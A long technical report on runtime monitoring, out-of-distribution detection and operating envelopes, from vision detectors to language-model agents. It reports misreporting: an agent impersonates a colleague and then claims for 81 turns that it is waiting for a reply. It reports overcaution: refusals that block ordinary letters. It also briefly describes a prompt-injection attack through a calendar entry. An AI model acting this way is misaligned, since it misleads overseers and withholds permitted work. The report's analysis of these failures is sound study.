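D = max |F_training(v) − F_batch(v)|

Take image brightness at the depot, where 60 percent of images show night, compared with 10 percent in the supplier's data. If every night image is darker than every day image, D is about 0.5. When the training sample is much larger than the batch, a gap above roughly 1.36/√n is statistically significant at the 5 percent level, where n is the batch size. Larger batches reveal smaller changes but take longer to collect:

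| Batch size | Smallest significant gap | Delay at one image a second | Delay at 20 patients a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.19 | 50 seconds | 2.5 days |
| 750 | 0.05 | 12.5 minutes | 5 weeks |
| 5,000 | 0.02 | 83 minutes | 8 months |

At the 5 percent level, one batch in twenty raises an alarm even if nothing has changed. With a new batch every 50 seconds, that means 86 false alarms a day. Raising the threshold from 0.19 to about 0.31 would reduce this to roughly one a week and still catch the change at the depot. These figures assume that the images are independent. Fifty consecutive video frames of the same street are nearly identical, so a test on them would raise many more false alarms.

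A batch test can detect a change in frequencies even when every image is familiar, which neither of the other monitors can do. But it is poor at catching isolated cases, because one foggy image in a batch of 50 changes D by at most 0.02.

Fraunhofer IESE's *Dealing with uncertainties of Machine Learning components (Part 1)* (2024) describes SafeML, a method based on the distance between inputs and the training data. Engineers set thresholds for this distance in advance, and at run time the software uses them to accept the model's output, disregard it or start a planned adaptation. In two trials, one with traffic signs and one with people, artificially blurred or fogged images were clearly further from the training data than ordinary test images.

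### Scoring a single input

Many detectors work with an already trained classifier and need no examples of unfamiliar inputs. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) divides the common ones into those that use the classifier's confidence and those that use the input's distance from the training data.

The simplest confidence score is the maximum softmax probability. A classifier first produces a number z for each class, and the softmax function turns these numbers into probabilities:

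p_k = e^(z_k) / Σ e^(z_j)

One way to detect inputs outside a classifier's range is to use its largest class probability as a score and reject any input that scores below a threshold. Suppose a classifier distinguishes pedestrians, cyclists and vehicles. For a clear image, its raw outputs are 4, 1 and 0, which the softmax function converts to probabilities of 0.94, 0.05 and 0.02, so the score is 0.94. For a foggy image, the raw outputs are 1.2, 0.9 and 0.5, and the score is 0.45. Developers usually set the threshold so that 95 percent of familiar test images pass. If that threshold is 0.6, the foggy image is rejected. But if an image of a deer also produces 4, 1 and 0, it passes as a pedestrian.

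The best-known distance score uses the Mahalanobis distance. Just before its final step, a neural network represents each image as a list of numbers called features. Developers calculate the average features μ_c of each class c in the training data, and a matrix Σ that describes how the features vary around those averages. For a new image with features h, the score is:

s = −min_c (h − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ_c)

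The minimum picks the nearest class, and the minus sign gives familiar images higher scores. Suppose there are two unrelated features, and the average pedestrian is at (10, 20), with standard deviations of 1 and 4. An image at (13, 24) has a squared distance of (3/1)² + (4/4)² = 10. An image at (11, 28) has a squared distance of (1/1)² + (8/4)² = 5. The second image counts as more familiar, although it is further away by ordinary distance, because pedestrians normally vary more in the second feature.

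The Mahalanobis score depends on which features the classifier has learned. Li, Lu and colleagues trained a classifier on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then tested it on dogs. It had not been trained to tell cats from dogs, so their features overlapped heavily, and the score had an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than chance.

### Current benchmark results

Researchers usually test detectors on classifiers trained on ImageNet. Test sets that resemble the training images are called "near", and those that look very unlike them are called "far". Park, Jung and colleagues (2026) explain in *Exploiting Local Flatness for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection* that for ImageNet, the OpenOOD benchmark sorts test sets into near and far by how hard they are to detect. Detectors therefore do worse on near sets partly by definition.

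The table combines results from three 2026 papers. *Attraction-Ranking Mismatch in Out-of-Distribution Detection* covers SSB-hard, a near set. *Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection* gives averages over three far sets. Both papers use ResNet-50. *Mind the Way You Select Negative Texts* (Xu, Xu and colleagues) uses a model trained to match images with captions. Its detector checks whether an image fits the names of the known classes better than a long list of other words. The last column shows how many unfamiliar images pass when the threshold accepts 95 percent of familiar ones.

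| Detector | Test images | AUROC | Unfamiliar images missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax | Near (SSB-hard) | 0.72 | 74% |
| Maximum softmax | Far (average of three sets) | 0.85 | 51% |
| Mahalanobis | Far (average of three sets) | 0.74 | 63% |
| Xu and colleagues | Near (NINCO) | 0.84 | 61% |
| Xu and colleagues | Far (Textures) | 0.97 | 18% |

The Mahalanobis method's average AUROC includes very different results, such as 0.90 on textures and only 0.64 on nature photographs. The image-and-caption model does best, but its 400 million training pairs may well include many of the supposedly unfamiliar objects. Newer methods for ordinary classifiers are only slightly better than earlier ones, with Park and colleagues reporting an average AUROC gain of 1.63 percentage points.

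An integrator also cannot safely choose a detector from a ranking. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger, 2026) tested 21 detectors on 56 versions of ResNet-50 that differed only in how they had been trained. The type of unfamiliar image explained 34 percent of the variation in detection performance (AUROC), and the pairing of detector and model explained another 21 percent. Detection improved as the model's accuracy rose to that of the standard version, then got slightly worse as accuracy rose further. A supplier that retrains a model for higher accuracy may therefore weaken its detector, and should test the retrained model and the detector together.

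These benchmarks mostly use new kinds of object, for which the classifier has no right answer. But a pedestrian in fog is still a pedestrian, so the results are little evidence of how well a detector would recognise fog at the depot.

### Why most alarms can be false

Suppose that 1 percent of inputs are out of range, and that a detector catches 95 percent of them and raises a false alarm for 5 percent of the rest. Of 10,000 inputs, 100 are out of range, and 95 of these trigger an alarm, as do 495 of the 9,900 in-range inputs. Only 95 of the 590 alarms, or about 16 percent, are correct.

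That detector is much better than most in the table. At the same 5 percent false-alarm rate, the softmax score catches about 26 percent of the unfamiliar images in SSB-hard, so only about 5 percent of its alarms would be right.

For half the alarms to be right at 95 percent detection, the false-alarm rate would have to fall below 1 percent. A stricter threshold can achieve this but misses more out-of-range inputs. Waiting for several alarms in a row may work better, since fog usually lasts longer than one image. If the system responds only after three consecutive alarms, and errors are independent, it responds to 86 percent of foggy sequences and about 0.01 percent of clear ones. The real improvement would be smaller because errors on consecutive images of the same scene are not independent. Waiting for three images also delays the vehicle's response.

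### When can detection be learned at all?

A detector learns only from familiar inputs. *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2022) examines when this can be enough. It defines detection as learnable if there is one algorithm that, given enough familiar examples, gets arbitrarily close to the lowest possible error in every situation under consideration.

Their analysis combines two error rates, with α as the share of unfamiliar inputs:

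R = (1 − α) × R_in + α × R_out

The overall error R is a weighted sum of R_in, the error on familiar inputs, and R_out, the error on unfamiliar ones. Detection is provably learnable only if the lowest possible R equals the same weighted sum of the lowest possible R_in and the lowest possible R_out. This condition fails when the two kinds of input overlap, for example if the same grey image could show either clear weather, which is familiar, or fog, which is not. Accepting every image makes R_in zero, and rejecting every image makes R_out zero, but no single rule does both. The best decision about grey images depends on how common fog is, and the training data do not contain that information.

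Detection can be impossible even when familiar and unfamiliar inputs don't overlap. If the training images show visibilities of 200 and 300 metres, they don't determine whether 250 metres is inside the range. Fang and colleagues proved that, for some common types of model, no algorithm handles every possible arrangement of separate familiar and unfamiliar inputs. But they also found conditions under which detection is learnable, such as when unfamiliar images differ clearly from familiar ones in both content and style. They concluded that nobody should expect one algorithm to work everywhere. In *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (2024), they proved similar limits for AUROC, so the problem isn't just the choice of a threshold.

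Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, reach a more optimistic conclusion. They confirm that separation alone isn't enough, but prove that detection is learnable if unfamiliar inputs are always at least some minimum distance from familiar ones. A detector can then accept only inputs closer than that to a training example. It never accepts an unfamiliar input, and with enough examples it accepts nearly all familiar ones. This fits the better benchmark results on images far from the training data. But in practice, an integrator rarely knows the minimum distance or whether one exists.

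### Unusual inputs and wrong answers

Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, argue that a monitor should catch wrong answers, whether or not the input is unusual, which they call out-of-model-scope detection. A model may handle an unfamiliar image correctly and fail on a familiar one. *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (2024) adds that models usually get even some of their training examples wrong.

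Krumpl and colleagues measured the difference. The table gives AUROCs for the softmax score and two detectors based on features. One uses the distance to the nearest training examples, and the other, GRAM, uses statistics from several layers of the network:

| Detector | Unfamiliar images vs familiar ones the model gets right | Unfamiliar images vs familiar ones it gets wrong | Right vs wrong answers on familiar images |
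|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax | 0.91 | 0.68 | 0.85 |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.63 |
| GRAM | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.50 |

GRAM detects unfamiliar images well but predicts errors on familiar ones no better than chance. The softmax score predicts errors fairly well, but for that reason it often confuses difficult familiar images with unfamiliar ones. These results settle much of the dispute in Guérin's favour, at least for integrators who mainly want to avoid wrong answers. *Adaptive Confidence Regularization for Multimodal Failure Detection* (2026) likewise cites several studies in which methods designed to detect unfamiliar inputs were generally worse at predicting failures.

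A model may still answer correctly when an input from outside its training data goes unflagged. Li, Lu and colleagues trained a model on one collection of sentence pairs to decide whether the second sentence follows from the first. When they gave it pairs from another collection, SNLI, confidence scores missed more than 95 percent of them. But SNLI involves the same kind of judgement with the same three possible answers, so the model may have been right about many of those pairs, in which case flagging them all would have thrown away good answers.

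A system can accept an answer only if the input is familiar enough and the classifier is confident enough, with a separate threshold for each. *From Misclassifications to Outliers* (Li, Sha and colleagues, 2026) reports that this worked considerably better than a confidence score alone on images far from the training data, but only very slightly better on images near it.

Other monitors check for errors more directly. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) describes one that checks an object detector's output for implausible sizes and positions, and for objects that vanish or change type from one frame to the next. If a pedestrian disappears for a single frame, the detector has probably made a mistake, even if the image is ordinary. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) proposes that a landing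 system discard its position estimate when the features inside the model that it normally uses to make the estimate are absent, even if the image looks normal and the model's confidence is high.

### Uncertainty wrappers and conformal prediction

An uncertainty wrapper is software around a finished model that estimates how likely the model's answer is to be wrong. It separately estimates the error rate under current conditions if the model is within its scope, and the probability that it is within its scope. Suppose the detector is wrong on 4 percent of in-scope images in light rain, and the wrapper puts the probability of being in scope at 90 percent. If every out-of-scope answer is conservatively counted as wrong, the estimated chance that the answer is right is 0.9 × 0.96, or about 86 percent. Separate estimates help the integrator choose a response, since a better camera might reduce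 errors in rain but wouldn't help with an input the model was never meant to handle.

The scope estimate is the harder of the two. Fraunhofer IESE's *Dealing with uncertainties of Machine Learning components (Part 2)* (2024) derives one from batches of 50 images. The researchers distorted traffic-sign images by different amounts, measured each batch's distance from the training data and the model's error rate on it, and fitted a curve to the results. At run time, the curve converts a new batch's distance into an estimate between 0 and 1. Ten batches of ordinary traffic signs scored 0.11 or less, while ten batches of house numbers scored 0.88 or more.

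House numbers are an easy test. In a second trial, a person detector's estimates were at most 0.15 on everyday photographs and about 0.44 on city street scenes. Fraunhofer IESE gives no error rates for the street scenes, so the detector may have performed better on them than the estimate suggests.

Conformal prediction provides a guarantee instead of a score. It returns a set of possible answers that contains the right one with a chosen probability, such as 95 percent. With 999 labelled calibration examples that played no part in training, it works like this:

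1. For each example, subtract the probability that the model gave to the right answer from 1. A high result means that the model did badly.
2. Sort the results and take the 950th smallest, say 0.8.
3. For a new input, include every answer for which the same calculation gives at most 0.8, which means every answer with a probability of at least 0.2.

The guarantee assumes exchangeability, meaning that the calibration examples and the new one were equally likely to come in any order. The new example's result is then equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the ranking, so it has at least a 95 percent chance of being among the first 950. This holds even if the model is poor, though a poor model will produce large sets.

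The assumption fails at the depot. Suppose the sets contain the right answer for 97 percent of day images and 77 percent of night images. The average is 0.9 × 97 + 0.1 × 77 = 95 percent with the supplier's mix, as promised, but 0.4 × 97 + 0.6 × 77 = 85 percent with the depot's. Reweighting the calibration examples can correct for a known change in the mix, but not for fog if none of the examples include it. Unknown objects are a worse problem, because no set of known classes can contain the right answer.

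The National Academies want developers to calibrate uncertainty estimates for the conditions after deployment. They can do this continuously if the correct answers become available soon after the predictions. A self-driving car, for example, can compare its prediction of a pedestrian's path with the actual path a few seconds later, but a hospital may have to wait days or months to learn whether a prediction was right.

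### What should follow an alarm?

On Ariane 5, the software detected the overflow and shut the unit down as specified, which caused the loss of the rocket. Detecting an out-of-range input helps only if the system can then do something better than continue. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026) accordingly considers both run-time assurance and contingency management as ways to reduce risk.

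The simplest response to an out-of-range input is to give no answer. This suits a photo-sorting program, but a vehicle still has to do something when its pedestrian detector gives no answer. Rejecting inputs can also exclude the cases that matter most. For example, Epic's first-hour rule for its sepsis model excluded up to 30 percent of sepsis encounters.

A system can instead fall back on another component, such as a radar that works in fog. The fallback's operating envelope must include the current conditions, and the fallback must not share the weakness that caused the alarm. Ariane's standby unit shared the weakness of the unit it backed up, and a second camera model trained on the same clear images would likewise be a poor backup in fog.

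Degrading means continuing with reduced performance. The depot's vehicles could slow to walking pace, which leaves more time to react and makes a collision less harmful. The component can also keep sending its best estimate, as the Ariane 5 Inquiry Board recommended for sensors, but it should add a warning that the downstream software can act on.

Asking a person works only if someone has time to answer. If the detector in the base-rate example handles 10,000 images a day and each alarm takes a minute to review, reviewing its 590 alarms takes almost ten hours, and 495 of them are false. Reviewers who see mostly false alarms may start to approve everything. Fog can also set off alarms in every vehicle at once, much as the power cut in San Francisco produced more requests than Waymo's remote staff could answer promptly.

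The choice depends partly on how much harm each option could do. When 16 percent of alarms are correct, stopping for every alarm is worthwhile if an unhandled out-of-range input does, on average, more than about six times as much harm as a stop. That seems likely for a vehicle moving slowly near pedestrians, but on a motorway an unnecessary stop can itself cause a crash.

Integrators can test the response to an alarm separately from the detector by triggering alarms on purpose. At the depot, they could send one vehicle false alarms at the expected rate, then trigger alarms in the whole fleet at once, to see whether the vehicles slow down safely and how long staff take to respond.

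## Can limits be written for a general-purpose language model?

The pedestrian detector has one task, so its supplier can at least try to list the conditions that matter. A general-purpose language model has no fixed task. Suppose an insurer rents access to one to read claim letters and enter the date of each accident in a database. The supplier didn't build the model with this task in mind, and other customers use the same model to write software or answer patients' questions.

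The usual ways of describing or checking inputs work badly for general-purpose language models. Out-of-distribution detection compares inputs with the training data, which for these models is vast and mostly secret. *Behold Mythos!*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, lists the training data of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 as undisclosed. A format check rules out little, because the model accepts almost any text.

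The right answer also depends on instructions that the integrator writes after the model is finished. The integrator could ask the model to find a date in a letter, translate the letter or summarize it. The expected loss R(Q) is undefined until someone chooses the task, so the supplier couldn't calculate it even with a perfect sample of the insurer's letters.

### What one supplier publishes

Suppliers of large language models publish system cards, which are long reports on a model's abilities and safety tests. Anthropic's 2026 card for Claude Opus 5 lists tests of software engineering, mathematical and scientific reasoning, long inputs, search, teams of agents, images, computer use and professional work. It also lists tests on multilingual, healthcare and life-science tasks.

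Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 covers one model in two configurations. Fable is for general use and has additional safeguards that block certain tasks in areas such as biology and cybersecurity.

Technical limits are easier to find. Anthropic's product page *Claude Fable 5* gives a context window (the amount of text the model can work with at once) of 1 million tokens and a maximum output of 128,000 tokens. According to Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)*, the newer Fable 5.2 has a context window of the same size and accepts text and images.

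This information helps the insurer choose a model, but leaves it with a lot to find out:

| Condition | What Anthropic states | What the insurer has to measure |
|---|---|---|
| Length | Up to 1 million tokens | Whether the model finds a date on page 300 of a claim file as reliably as on page 1 |
| Language | The tests include multilingual tasks | Accuracy on letters from its Spanish-speaking customers |
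| Task | The tests include professional work | Accuracy at finding accident dates |
| Image quality | The model accepts images | Accuracy on faxes and handwriting |
| Refusals | Safeguards can decline requests | How many ordinary letters they block |

A good benchmark score in Spanish would be encouraging, but the benchmark is unlikely to contain handwritten accounts of car accidents.

Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5.2* is closer to the declaration of limitation that the Ariane 5 Inquiry Board wanted. It tells developers what to do if the model ends its turn before finishing the work or repeats existing code instead of merging it, and it also covers instructions written for earlier models. The supplier is well placed to know about such behaviour, but the insurer still has to find out how often the model does this with the insurer's own letters.

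Refusals are an input limit that the supplier adds on purpose. For example, a letter about a chemical spill might trigger a safeguard even though the insurer only wants the date from it. Anthropic advises companies that use Fable 5 to plan for refusals and for retrying on another Claude model.

A supplier can also deliberately make a model worse on some inputs without the interface revealing it. A commenter in *System Card*, a Hacker News discussion of the Fable 5 card, quoted a passage about requests for help with developing frontier language models. Few integrators make such requests, but Anthropic had limited the model's effectiveness on them in a way that users could not see. In a later revision of the card, Anthropic described a safeguard that falls back to an Opus model instead.

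### What European law asks for

Since August 2025, Article 53 of the EU AI Act has required providers of new general-purpose models to give documentation to companies that intend to build the models into their own systems. The documentation must allow those companies to understand the model's capabilities and limitations and to meet their own legal duties. Providers of free, open-source models are exempt unless the model poses what the Act calls systemic risk.

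Annex XII sets the minimum content. The items most relevant to inputs are:

- the tasks the model is meant to perform and the kinds of system it can be part of
- the acceptable use policy
- the type and format of inputs and outputs, and their maximum size
- information about the training, testing and validation data, where applicable, including their type and origin and how the provider curated them.

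The voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, includes a documentation form that follows this list. For inputs, the provider marks which types the model accepts, such as text or images, and gives a maximum size for each.

The insurer would learn from the form that its letters fit into the model. The annex has no item for accuracy by language, kind of document or image quality. The general requirement to explain limitations could cover such results, but a provider can't report how well the model reads claim letters if nobody has tested it on them. The law therefore leaves most of the description of the operating envelope to the integrator.

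### What tools and agents declare

Language models increasingly work with other software and with one another. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is an open standard for connecting models to tools such as databases and calendars. In the version of 28 July 2026, each tool has a name, a description and an input schema, and may also have a title, icons, an output schema and annotations (Model Context Protocol, *Tools*, 2026).

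The input schema can express quite exact limits. Model Context Protocol (2026) is the first version to allow every keyword of JSON Schema 2020-12, a standard notation for describing the structure of data. A supplier could use it to require a number between −32,768 and 32,767, or to limit speed to 15 km/h when the light is below 50 lux. But the schema applies only to values that the caller passes to the tool, so it can't rule out use in fog unless visibility is one of them.

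Much still depends on the description, as units show. In the specification's examples, one weather tool returns text that gives the temperature in Fahrenheit, while another returns a plain number whose description alone says it is in Celsius. If a language model copies 72 from the first tool into a field meant for Celsius, the value passes a check that it is a number.

The annotations are four yes-or-no fields: whether a tool only reads data, whether it can destroy something, whether repeating a call is safe, and whether it deals with the outside world. Model Context Protocol (2026) stressed in a March blog post that these are only hints, which software must not trust unless it trusts the tool's supplier. A field for reliability would have the same weakness, since a supplier could write "99 percent" without testing anything.

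The post also explains why a description of one tool can't show whether a whole system is safe. Language models follow instructions in the text they read, and can't reliably tell the user's instructions from an attacker's. Researchers demonstrated an attack with a malicious calendar entry, a calendar tool and a tool that runs code. The danger comes from combining access to private data, text from strangers and a way to send data out. The insurer's model already reads letters from strangers, so giving it access to customer records and email would create this danger even if each tool worked as described.

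The Agent2Agent protocol (A2A) connects whole agents, which are language models that work on a task over many steps and can use tools. The agents may belong to different companies, and each publishes an agent card that lists its skills. Google Cloud's *Package lf.a2a.v1*, a reference for version 1 of the protocol, describes skills as behaviours that an agent "is likely to succeed at". The card has no field for how likely success is or under which conditions. In Google Cloud's *AgentCard*, which describes a shorter version of the card, the description field is for the agent's "domain of action/solution space". This resembles an operational design domain, but it is free text.

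| Information | MCP tool | A2A agent card |
|---|---|---|
| Form of the input | Schema with types and ranges | Media types, such as plain text |
| Purpose | Description | Description, keywords and example requests |
| Side effects | Four optional hints | No field |
| Conditions tested | No field | No field |
| Measured reliability | No field | No field |
| Custom information | Custom metadata | Extensions |

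Suppliers could put tested conditions in the custom fields. Off-the-shelf MCP software ignores metadata it doesn't recognise, but an A2A agent can mark an extension as required, which obliges the other side to understand and follow it. A group of companies could therefore agree on an extension for tested conditions without changing the protocol.

### How false assumptions travel between agents

*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent in a simulated company that had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find some software. The agent renamed its own chat account "Alex Turner", sent the question to a different colleague, and then reported for 81 turns that it was waiting for a reply. Every later step relied on the assumption that Alex had received the message.

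They analysed 95 failed runs of six multi-agent systems to see where such errors begin. In the median run, the first fault came 18 percent of the way through. In 72 percent of the runs, something in the record contradicted the mistaken belief before the run failed, and in 88 percent of those cases no agent acted on the contradiction. Agents or tools flagged a problem in 31 percent of runs, but no response removed the error.

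These percentages are less certain because a language model did the annotation, although the researchers compared its results with human labels where they could. The sample also contains only failures, so it can't show how often agents notice a contradiction and recover. It therefore doesn't support the conclusion that agents usually ignore evidence.

In 26 of 58 runs with hand-built agent teams, the model provider's content filter stopped the coordinating agent, and the surrounding software then produced a final answer that no agent had written. An integrator that doesn't plan for refusals could build the same fault into a new system. This finding came from a text search of all the logs in one collection, so it doesn't depend on the annotator.

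In *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?*, Shekkizhar, Jwalapuram and colleagues (2026) studied agents that work for different people or organisations and can't see one another's files. They used recent models such as Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6, and recorded more than 2,500 runs in 488 scenarios ranging from shared legal work to contract negotiations.

They found no case in which an agent refetched a document or repeated a query to check another agent's factual claim. Agents checked such claims only when the protocol required it. Agents with a full directory of colleagues often contacted nobody unless the task named the missing documents. In an antitrust case, one agent reported that an expert's report was "not provided", though another agent in the directory had it.

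Agents can also be wrong about their own abilities. One agent claimed to have no web access because its browser was disabled, although it could have reached the web with a script. If an agent doesn't know what it can do, an accurate agent card won't be enough. The survey *Beyond Individual Intelligence* (2026) describes AgentAsk, a scheme that lists four kinds of failed handoff: capability gaps like this one, data gaps, referential drift and signal corruption.

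Shekkizhar and colleagues relied partly on automated tagging and do not claim to have measured how common each failure is. But the lack of independent checks across so many runs is strong evidence that an integrator shouldn't count on agents to verify one another's claims unprompted.

#### Measuring how much error gets through

Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *From Local Errors to System Failures*, ran the same task with and without an inserted error and compared what each agent received and produced. They scored the differences from 0 to 1 for four kinds of error, such as factual mistakes and irrelevance. For a single agent, their model is:

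x_in = A × f

x_out = M × x_in

Here f lists the errors arriving from the original source and from other agents. A describes how strongly these errors affect the agent's input, and M describes how much of the input error remains in the agent's output.

Suppose a system has two agents, a writer and a checker, and only one kind of error. A false source has an error of 0.5, and the writer passes on 80 percent of it, or 0.4. If the checker reads only the writer's text and passes on half the error, the final error is 0.2. If the checker also reads the false source, and the source's error has a weight of 0.6, the checker's input error is 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.7 and the final error is 0.35. Giving the checker the source increases the final error in this example because the source is false.

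Yu and colleagues estimated A and M for each agent and combined them to predict how strongly errors would reach the final answer. Across three Qwen models, the predicted and measured rankings of test conditions had an average correlation of 0.84, compared with 0.47 for a method that predicted the result directly. Giving retrieved evidence to the agent the method identified as weakest raised accuracy by an average of 19 percentage points over no retrieval and used 16 percent more tokens.

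M is the closest thing in these studies to a measured response to bad input that a supplier could publish. But the researchers fitted it for particular roles in a fixed workflow, so an integrator who uses different instructions would have to measure it again. M also measures how much the output changes, not how likely the final answer is to be wrong.

Agents that each work correctly can still fail as a team. *Global Coherence* (2026) derives an exact condition for such failures. In its studies, supplying the missing shared information removed the failures, but the tested changes to how the models reasoned did not.

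### Does breadth make limits unnecessary, or impossible?

A model trained on almost every language, subject and style might not need stated limits, because few inputs would differ much from its training data. Some evidence supports this. Whisper's varied training recordings probably explain why speech cascades coped well with noise, and Anthropic found Opus 5 substantially stronger than its predecessor in every area.

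A model can be familiar with a kind of input and still lack the information it needs to give the right answer. Suppose a claim letter gives the accident date as 3/4/2026. A capable model has learned that this means 4 March in the United States and 3 April in Britain, but the letter may not show which convention the writer used. More training can't supply that fact, but the insurer can, by including the policy's country in the model's input. The insurer also has to decide whether it wants the date of the accident or the date when someone discovered the damage.

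The opposite argument is that breadth makes an envelope impossible to write. A supplier testing 100 tasks in 50 languages, at five lengths and with four kinds of source document, would have 100,000 combinations to cover. At up to 385 examples each, as with combinations of road or weather conditions, the supplier could need 38.5 million examples, and the list would still leave out most tasks that customers invent.

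This argument is persuasive against a complete envelope but not against a partial one. A supplier can state the maximum input length, the languages it has tested, the requests its safeguards block and the weaknesses it has found. Each of these saves integrators work. There is no comparable way to establish an envelope in advance for an agent that takes on any task from any user, so such an agent depends more on limits on what it may do.

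The third option is to set the envelope for each application, using the integrator's own tests. Eric Drexler's 2019 report *Reframing Superintelligence* describes advanced AI as a collection of services that perform bounded tasks with limited time and resources. A general model can supply many such services, and each can have its own envelope even though the model has none.

Companies already do this in part. Anthropic reports that customers with early access to Fable 5 ran their own tests. *Fantastic Adaptive Taxonomies and How to Use Them* (2026) similarly argues that developers have to derive failure categories for an agent system from that system's own records, since a general list doesn't reflect its tools, roles and subject. General lists still help at the start, and the paper calls an existing one with 14 kinds of failure a strong baseline.

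### An envelope for claim letters

There seems to be no established counterpart to OpenODD for language models or agents. But an integrator can write down the same kind of information for one task. With invented figures, the insurer's version might look like this:

| Kind of letter | Share of letters | Correct dates in test | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typed English, up to 10 pages | 80% | 392 of 400 (98%) | Enter the date |
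| Typed Spanish, up to 10 pages | 12% | 380 of 400 (95%) | Enter the date |
| Handwritten, up to 10 pages | 6% | 320 of 400 (80%) | Send to a clerk |
| Anything else | 2% | Not tested | Send to a clerk |

The model handles 92 percent of the letters, with an expected accuracy of (0.80 × 98 + 0.12 × 95) / 0.92, or about 97.6 percent. The insurer can recalculate this figure if it gains more Spanish-speaking customers. It should also record the model version, the instructions and the rule for ambiguous dates, because changing any of them could change the results.

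Software can count pages, but recognising handwriting or Spanish may take another learned component, which will also make mistakes. If it lets through 5 percent of the handwritten letters, those make up 0.3 percent of all letters, and a fifth of their dates will be wrong. These errors are tolerable here, but the insurer has to include them in the test.

The clerks who label the test letters can share the insurer's hidden assumptions. If they all read 3/4 as 4 March, a model that does the same will get a perfect score on those letters, including the ones from Britain. The insurer would need the actual accident dates from another source, such as police reports, to find the problem.

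A test also provides little evidence about rare failures. If a model makes no errors on 300 random letters, the insurer can be 95 percent confident only that the error rate is below about 1 percent, since a model with that rate would pass the test about 5 percent of the time. An insurer that processes a million letters a year could still get almost 10,000 wrong dates.

Repeating the test is fairly cheap once the test letters are labelled. Anthropic published the card for Fable 5.1 on 1 September 2026 and released Fable 5.2 ten weeks later. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) gives a price of $8 per million input tokens. If the 1,200 letters average 5,000 tokens, the input costs $48, and the output is extra. Labelling the letters costs far more, but the labels stay valid when the model changes.

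This approach suits narrow tasks like the insurer's, but it is harder to apply to an agent that chooses its own steps, because the agent's later inputs depend on its earlier decisions. The integrator can still limit which tools the agent may use, and have ordinary software check important facts between steps. For the insurer, such a check could reject an accident date that is in the future or outside the policy period.

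Some failures will get past all of these measures. *When Errors Become Narratives* (2026) studied incidents in a working agent system in which no task visibly failed and every detector reported normal operation. People discovered these incidents hours to months later. To look for such cases, the insurer could have a clerk read a random sample of accepted letters each week, including letters that passed every check.
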